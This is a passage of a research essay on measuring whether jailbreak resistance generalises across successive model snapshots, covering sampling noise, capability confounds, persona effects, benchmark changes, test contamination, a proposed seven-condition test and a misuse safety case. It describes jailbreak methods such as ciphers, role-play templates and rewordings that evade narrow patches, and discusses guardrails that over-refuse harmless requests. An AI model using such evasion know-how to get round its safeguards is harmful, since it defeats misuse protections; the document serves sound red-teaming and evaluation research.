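A chat model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Angell and colleagues measured this with ten replies to each jailbreak prompt. The scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five, and the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.75 apart for about a quarter. Making the model always pick the most likely token reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. Angell and colleagues note that two GPT-4 snapshots still gave different replies to the same prompt at that setting.

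If a prompt works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A prompt that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. If a researcher tested two identical versions, allowing one attempt per request on the first and ten on the second, their success rates could appear 55 percentage points apart. The past-tense experiment allowed up to twenty rewritings per request, which inflated its success rates in the same way.

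Allowing many attempts on both versions can hide a difference between them. Suppose an update cuts a prompt's chance of working from 50% to 30% per attempt. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.9% to 97.2%. Someone who saw only those last two figures would conclude that the update had barely reduced the weakness.

Testing only prompts that worked on the old version can make jailbreaks look version-specific when they aren't. Suppose 1,000 prompts each work 30% of the time on both versions. A researcher tries each one once on the old version, keeps the roughly 300 that work, and tries those once on the new version. Only about 90 work again, so the update seems to have blocked 70% of the jailbreaks. Retrying the same prompts on the old version would have shown about the same drop. Jailbreaks collected from the internet may have this problem too, because people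 tend to post a prompt after it has worked for them, perhaps only once.

### Models that cannot follow the jailbreak

A jailbreak fails if the model refuses it, but also if the model does not understand it well enough to answer:

attack success rate = share of prompts not refused × share of those answered usefully

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, inside 28 jailbreaks and measured how much the scores of five Claude models fell. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. In percentage points, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1.

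Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Haiku 4.5 could not decode several ciphers that Opus 4.5 could read. Jailbreaks without a cipher, such as role-play, reduced performance much less in every model except Haiku. The ability problem is therefore largest for encoded requests, and a comparison that uses only plain-language templates partly avoids it.

Here is how ability could distort a comparison of versions, with invented figures for encoded requests:

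| | Not refused | Of those, answered usefully | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| New version, same guardrail | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| New version, better guardrail | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The more capable version looks three times as easy to jailbreak if its guardrail is unchanged, and no safer than the old version if its guardrail is much better. Both results would overstate how much of the old weakness survived safety training. The rise from 18% to 54% would still matter to anyone worried about misuse, because the new version really would give more harmful answers, but it would be wrong to blame the guardrail for the rise.

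The bias is reversed when the newer model is smaller, as can happen when a provider switches to a cheaper model. The new model may fail to follow a complicated jailbreak, and its confused reply then looks like evidence that its guardrails stop unfamiliar attacks.

Zhu and colleagues probably understate how much performance an ordinary attacker would lose, because they tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than many real tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training by an average of 40%.

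### Harmless instructions that change the result

A model's system instructions can change how well a jailbreak works even if they have nothing to do with safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, used three automated attacks to make jailbreak prompts for each of seven open-weight models without a persona. They then reused the same prompts after giving the models short descriptions of a personality to adopt, such as a conscientious or an extraverted one.

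In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona made the jailbreaks work more often. With one attack, the success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% when the model had a conscientious persona. With another, the rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% with the persona that lowered it most. None of the personas made any of the models answer a plain harmful request, so testing only plain requests would have missed the effect.

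The results include two consecutive releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. These are the success rates for one attack, a random search:

| Persona | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% |
| Open to experience | 84% | 82% |
| Conscientious | 76% | 86% |
| Extraverted | 80% | 38% |
| Agreeable | 72% | 52% |
| Neurotic | 72% | 72% |

Without a persona, the update to Llama 3.1 seems not to have changed the jailbreak success rate. It seems to have cut that rate by more than half with the extraverted persona and raised it slightly with the conscientious one. Chu and colleagues, who used no personas, found Llama 3.1 much harder to jailbreak with a random search, so the two teams' results conflict even without a persona.

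Ordinary instructions had similar effects. On Llama-2-13B, 14% of the jailbreaks worked by default, but 64% worked when the model was given the role of a philosophy tutor and 4% when it was given the role of a performance engineer. The wording of a persona also affected the success rate, which averaged 18.4% across ten paraphrases of the agreeable persona, compared with 6% for the original.

All seven models date from before 2025, and each rate rests on 50 harmful requests, so a difference of ten points is five requests. The largest effects are too big to dismiss as noise. Park and colleagues got a fall from 54% to 2% without changing the model. Such effects are a particular problem for comparisons made through a chat product, where the provider can change the system instructions without telling anyone. If an old jailbreak stops working after such a change, it may look as though the jailbreak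 depended on the old model or the provider trained the new one to resist it.

### A benchmark that changes between editions

MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, reported an average resilience gap of 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. These are versions of the benchmark, not of a model, and the method changed between them. The smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that jailbreaks have become less than half as effective, or that newer guardrails generalise.

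Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0 as the first complete run of their method, with new procedures for choosing the systems, requests and attacks and for checking the judges against human labels. They say such choices could affect earlier results, making it hard to separate a system's resistance from the way they measured it. They present version 1.0 as a fixed baseline for later editions.

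The choice of systems alone could account for a large difference. In version 1.0, the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points, slightly more than the overall figure in version 0.5. For the average across all eight systems to be 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5, if every system counted equally:

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.5

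With five small systems and three large ones, the same averages would give an overall gap of about 13 points:

(5 × 21 − 3 × 0.5) ÷ 8 ≈ 12.9

The reported gap would then have been 70% larger, even with no change to any guardrail. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between small and large systems as tentative because they tested so few systems.

Errors by the judges can also distort the measured gap. Maple and colleagues found that the judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe. If the judges did this equally often for plain and jailbroken requests, both measured rates of unsafe replies would be too high and the gap between them too small. If they did it more often for jailbroken requests, the gap could be too large. The team also dropped one of its twelve attacks from the results because the judges could not score it properly.

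A fall in the gap from 19.8 to 7.57 would count as progress only if both tests covered successive versions of the same models and used the same requests, attacks, judges, definition of harm and settings. The average would also have to give each system, attack and subject the same weight in both tests. The baseline rate must also not have risen, because a rise alone would shrink the gap.

### Refusing too much

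An attack success rate does not show whether a guardrail detects harmful requests or refuses anything unusual. Suppose two versions each refuse 95% of harmful requests in unfamiliar templates, but the first refuses 5% of harmless requests in the same templates and the second refuses 70%. Both have an attack success rate of 5%, so a test limited to harmful requests would make them appear to generalise equally well, even though the second is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

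Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside ability scores, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe. General ability tests could still fail to show that a guardrail blocks harmless prompts, since their questions rarely appear in jailbreak-like templates. The early Sangfor guardrail that blocked most role-play, harmful or not, might have done well on ordinary questions.

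The error can also make a better guardrail look worse. If an update stops a model from refusing harmless role-play, a few more harmful role-play prompts may get through. The attack success rate would rise, and the previous version's protection would look like a temporary fix, even if the new version was much better at telling harmful role-play from harmless role-play.

### Test prompts that enter training

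Once researchers publish a set of test prompts, a developer can train the next version to refuse them. A developer may also do this by accident, by collecting training text from the internet that includes the prompts and examples of refusals. The new version then does better on the published test than on similar prompts outside its training data, so its guardrail appears to generalise more than it does.

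Researchers already use the same public requests for training and testing. Angell and colleagues took the refusal examples for their distillation experiment from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Huang and colleagues used it to train a smaller version of their judge, and Park and colleagues used 50 of its requests to test models. These studies trained and tested different models, so the overlap doesn't make them wrong. But a developer who trained a model on AdvBench refusals and then reported its results on AdvBench would be testing it partly on what it had memorised.

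The size of the error depends on how much of the test the model was trained on. Suppose a new version still answers 40% of jailbroken requests in general, but has learned to refuse half of the requests in a public test regardless of wording. Its success rate on that test would be 20%. The baseline rate on the same requests would probably fall too, so comparing the two rates would not reveal the problem. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of a fall in the success rate came from memorised prompts.

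MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private to stop developers from fitting their models to the benchmark and to avoid helping attackers. This makes it harder for outsiders to check whether two editions used the same attacks, so MLCommons keeps the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review. Its separate safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, divided between a public practice set and a private test set.

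## A test across successive releases that would separate the views

Existing studies include most parts of a test that could distinguish the three views, but none combines them. The design below is a proposal based on those studies, and the results in its worked examples are invented.

### The seven conditions

The researcher chooses two or more successive snapshots of one model, calls each by its dated name rather than an alias, and sends the same harmful requests to all of them. There are seven conditions:

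1. The plain request, which gives the baseline rate.
2. The request inside a published template, copied exactly from a version that circulated before the newer snapshot came out.
3. A harmless question inside the same template. Here the researcher counts refusals, and also wrong answers.
4. The request inside rewordings of the template that keep its meaning.
5. The request inside new templates of the same attack family, which people write from a short description of the idea without seeing the original.
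6. The request inside templates from held-out families.
7. A regenerated attack, with the same budget of attempts against each snapshot.

The researcher should write the rewordings before running any and report their average. Reporting only the best one would make rewording look more effective than it is.

Sorting templates into families needs human judgement. Chen and colleagues had an assistant check their automatic grouping of attacks in the game Tensor Trust. Of the 30 pairs that narrowly missed being grouped together, 73% used the same technique. A researcher who grouped templates only by similar wording could treat a family as held out even though the guardrail had trained on the same idea in other words.

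An outsider also doesn't know which families the provider trained on. The best substitute is to write templates based on ideas the researcher has not found in public collections, keep them unpublished, and run them only once both snapshots are available. Running them on the old snapshot earlier would put them in the provider's logs, and the provider could then train the new snapshot on them.

The regenerated attack must use the same attacker model, instructions and judge for both snapshots. The researcher should record how many attempts each success took, because with enough attempts the attack may succeed on nearly every request with both snapshots. The researcher should then try the prompts found on each snapshot on the other, to see whether they exploit something the two share.

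Tests of the snapshots should alternate over the same days, with some of the published templates repeated at the start and end. If a snapshot's results on these templates change, the provider may have altered a filter. Random variation has become harder to control. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Earlier versions of the interface reject any value but the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. A comparison that spans this change should use the default throughout and collect several replies to each prompt.

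### The wording effect

The wording effect measures how much of an update's protection depends on the exact text of a template:

wording effect = (fall in ASR for exact templates) − (fall in ASR for reworded templates)

If the success rate of the exact templates falls from 60% to 10% and that of the rewordings falls from 55% to 45%, the wording effect is 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points. A value near zero means the update reduced both rates by about the same amount. The calculation requires all four rates, but Shen and colleagues (2023) measured only three because they ran the rewordings only on the November snapshot.

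The wording effect can mislead when rewordings succeeded less often than exact templates before the update. Suppose an update blocks 80% of previously successful jailbreaks, regardless of wording. The success rate falls from 60% to 12% for exact templates and from 30% to 6% for rewordings. This gives a wording effect of 24 points, even though wording made no difference to what was blocked. The researcher should therefore also report each fall as a share of its starting rate, which here is 80% for both. In Tensor Trust, the difference between exact and similar texts nearly vanished when the falls were measured this way.

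### Three invented cases

Each cell of this table gives the rate on the old snapshot, then on the new one. The rates are attack success rates, except in the third row, which gives refusal rates on harmless questions.

| Condition | Narrow fix | General improvement | Vanished quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5% → 5% | 5% → 4% | 5% → 5% |
| Published template | 60% → 12% | 60% → 12% | 60% → 12% |
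| Harmless question in the template (refused) | 2% → 45% | 2% → 3% | 2% → 2% |
| Rewordings | 54% → 48% | 54% → 11% | 20% → 18% |
| New templates, same family | 50% → 47% | 50% → 12% | 22% → 21% |
| Held-out families | 40% → 39% | 40% → 14% | 40% → 39% |
| Regenerated attack | 85% → 83% | 85% → 35% | 85% → 84% |
| Wording effect | 42 points | 5 points | 46 points |

The published template gives the same result in all three cases.

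In the narrow fix, the provider has trained the model to recognise the template. Rewordings of the template still work, and the model now refuses almost half of the harmless questions written in it. In the general improvement, the success rate of every kind of attack falls by at least half, and the model still answers harmless questions written in the template.

In the third case, the template stopped working without anyone fixing it. It had depended on the model's odd response to its exact wording, which disappeared when the provider retrained the model for another purpose. The wording effect is nearly the same as for the narrow fix, so it isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. But in the third case, the rewordings never worked well on the old snapshot, and the new snapshot still answers the harmless questions.

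Real results will be less clear-cut. A provider might add harmless examples to its training, as Sangfor did, and produce a narrow fix without the extra refusals. The main evidence that the template had not relied on a quirk of wording would then be that the rewordings worked on the old snapshot.

### What each view predicts

| Condition | Jailbreaks exploit general features | Jailbreaks and fixes belong to one version | Newer guardrails stop unfamiliar attacks |
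|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Little change | Little change | Little change or a small fall |
| Published template | Fails if the provider has trained against it | Fails | Fails |
| Harmless question in the template | No clear prediction | More refusals after a fix based on wording, no change after a lost quirk | Few refusals |
| Rewordings | Still work | Still work after a fix based on wording, and never worked well if the template used a quirk | Fail about as often as the original |
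| New templates, same family | Still work | Success on the old snapshot is a poor guide to success on the new one | Mostly fail |
| Held-out families | The same families work on both snapshots | Different families work on each snapshot | Work much less often |
| Regenerated attack | Succeeds about as often, and many of its prompts work on both snapshots | Succeeds about as often, but few of its prompts work on both snapshots | Succeeds less often or needs more attempts |

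Several results would not separate all the views. If the published template fails while rewordings and new searches succeed, that counts against the third view for this update, but either of the other two could be right. To separate those two, the researcher has to look at which attacks succeed on each snapshot, because both views predict similar numbers of successes.

The test also fails to separate the views if the exact template, its rewordings and new templates from the same family all stop working, but held-out families still work. The provider may have trained against the whole family, or retraining may have removed a quirk the family depended on. An outsider could check whether other updates had the same effect, but only the provider's training records would show which explanation is right.

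A fall in every condition would support the third view's claim about the new guardrail without refuting the first view's explanation of why jailbreaks work. The third condition includes wrong answers as well as refusals because the researcher would also have to rule out a loss of ability. A model that can no longer follow a long template or decode an encoded prompt will get the harmless question wrong.

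The results favour no view if the attacks almost always fail on both snapshots, or if the search almost always succeeds within a few attempts. The study needs stronger attacks in the first case and a smaller search budget in the second.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a fall in attack success rate from 30% to 20%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. For independent requests, the number needed in each condition on each snapshot is:

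n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference to be detected.

Jailbreak attempts are seldom independent, because a template that works for one request is likely to work for others. If the researcher puts 30 requests into each template and the correlation between results within a template is 0.3, the number must be multiplied by the design effect:

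design effect = 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.3 = 9.7

That raises the number of attempts from 290 to about 2,800, or 94 templates with 30 requests each. The correlation of 0.3 is assumed, but a small pilot study could estimate it.

Using more templates with fewer requests in each is much cheaper:

| Requests per template | Design effect | Attempts per condition on each snapshot | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
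| 1 | 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 640 | 128 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1,070 | 108 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 2,800 | 94 |

Using five requests per template instead of 30 cuts the number of attempts by more than three quarters and requires only 34 more templates. With a correlation of 0.3, the study needs at least 87 templates (290 × 0.3), however many requests it uses with each.

By the same arithmetic, even a very large test may provide little information about templates in general. Shen and colleagues used 107,250 attempts from 55 templates, or 1,950 per template. At a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 180 independent attempts. The set is much more informative about those 55 templates.

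Running the same pairs of template and request on both snapshots usually reduces the number of attempts needed, because the researcher can compare each pair with itself. Estimating the wording effect requires more attempts because it combines four uncertain rates. If the rate for exact templates falls from 30% to 20% while the rate for rewordings stays at 30%, detecting that 10-point effect takes about 620 independent attempts for each of the four rates. Detecting a 20-point effect, with exact templates falling to 10%, takes about 140. A moderately sized study could therefore detect a large wording effect but would often miss a small one.

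A hundred templates from three held-out families are still a sample of only three families, so they give a poor idea of what a fourth would do. In Tensor Trust, Chen and colleagues based their main estimate of how much changing a defence helped on 62 groups of similar attacks, but the five most heavily weighted groups carried 45% of the weight. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups at random, which gave a range of 13.3 to 36.2 points for their estimate of 24.5. A study of model updates should resample whole families in the same way.

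Researchers should also choose their main comparisons in advance. The obvious choices are the wording effect and the result on held-out families. If they tested all seven conditions separately and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30%, assuming independent tests.

### What outsiders cannot separate

An ordinary customer can run all seven conditions but usually cannot tell which layer of the guardrail caused a refusal, or switch off the provider's filters to test the model alone.

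Classifiers added or updated after a model's release can distort the comparison even when both snapshots have fixed weights. Anthropic says it regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. Suppose a template worked 60% of the time when the old snapshot came out, and the provider later put every snapshot behind a classifier, which cut the old snapshot's rate to 15%. If the template works 12% of the time on the new snapshot behind the same classifier, a test run today would show an improvement of only three points. The success rate has actually fallen by 48 points since the old snapshot came out, but the test would miss 45 of them because the classifier now protects the old snapshot too.

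One remedy is to test each snapshot soon after its release and again when its successor appears. This works for published templates, which the provider can already read, but it would expose the held-out ones to the provider. A changelog helps only partly. OpenAI lists dated releases, such as GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, but has also changed models without notice, so a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing changed.

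Someone with inside access could test the old and new models, each with the old and new filters. This would show how much of the change came from the model and how much from the filters. With access to training records, they could also identify which jailbreak families were actually held out.

Developers have given some evaluators part of this access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of OpenAI's models could use versions without safety filters and "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse. The longest continuous period of access before release was between two and three weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies also relaxed some of their external safeguards for tests of each other's models and published the results in August 2025.

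Governments' access depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to its systems at various stages of development. A year later, the company declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

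METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the deepest access so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October 2026. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks. Evaluators in the lowest of its three access tiers need approval to publish.

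METR may be in a position to run the four combinations, but Reuters does not mention such a test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that these arrangements are voluntary and leave the companies with considerable control over what outsiders investigate. The most useful small step towards comparing guardrails would be for providers to publish the date of each filter change and the snapshots it affects, which they could do without revealing anything about how the filter works.

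### How long old snapshots stay available

The test has to be run while both snapshots are still available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns. In practice the notice can be shorter than six months. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027.

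Successive snapshots still overlap for long enough to allow a careful study. OpenAI is due to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, almost 13 months after the date of the GPT-5.1 snapshot. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by negotiating dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its snapshot date. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are all still active, and Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. Researchers could therefore run the full design on three successive releases. They could also run the newer attacker model against Fable 5, the test missing from Franco's study.

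Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who want to compare versions. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and explains that the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in line with their number. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3 after retiring it in January 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that the company has made no similar commitment for future models.

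To restore an old model with its original guardrail, the provider would have to keep the weights and any filters and system instructions it used at the time. Researchers outside the company can save the replies to all seven conditions before the provider shuts down a snapshot. A better judge could later rescore those replies, but they couldn't be used to test a new attack.

### The decision the result would inform

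A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The example shows where a narrow fix could lead to a wrong decision.

The developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. It then adds the time spent evading the guardrail to the time an unrestricted attacker would need:

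total time = time to make the requests + time to evade the guardrail

The developer estimates the risk from this total and how long it expects novices to persist. It releases the model only if the risk is below the threshold, and the red team keeps searching after release. If the estimate rises towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the guardrail or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and the inputs to the risk estimate highly uncertain.

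The developer patches the guardrail every 24 hours by training it on newly discovered jailbreaks. The protection this gives depends on whether the patches also block reworded versions of those jailbreaks. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs 20 days' worth of answers and takes five days to find a universal jailbreak. The developer detects and patches it after one day of use.

- With narrow patches, the attacker spends an hour each morning rewording the same jailbreak. The whole attempt takes about 25 days.
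- With general patches, the attacker needs a new five-day search for every day of answers. The attempt takes 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 days.

If most novices would give up after two months, the first guardrail leaves the risk close to that of an unprotected model, while the second stops most attempts. A developer that checked only whether the exact old jailbreak still worked would see the same result for both guardrails.

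Clymer and colleagues propose a way to check this. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each to a different member of the team, to see how well the patching works. This resembles the fourth condition of the proposed test, and the wording effect would measure the result. It would not show what happens when an attacker switches to a different family of jailbreaks. Patches trained on known attacks have given much weaker protection in that case.

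They also bar the developer from training on the red team's prompts except through the normal patching process. Otherwise, the guardrail could "overfit" to the team's strategies, and the time to find a jailbreak could rise for that reason alone.

The developer could use the test to decide whether a patch counts as a correction within the one-month limit. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears. If the developer applies a narrow patch in the first month and records the problem as solved, reworded versions of the jailbreak can keep raising the risk for the next two months. A large wording effect would be a reason to restrict access until broader training is ready. If the old jailbreak failed only because a quirk had disappeared, the developer would have no new evidence about the guardrail's strength and would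 need to measure again how long the red team takes on the new snapshot.
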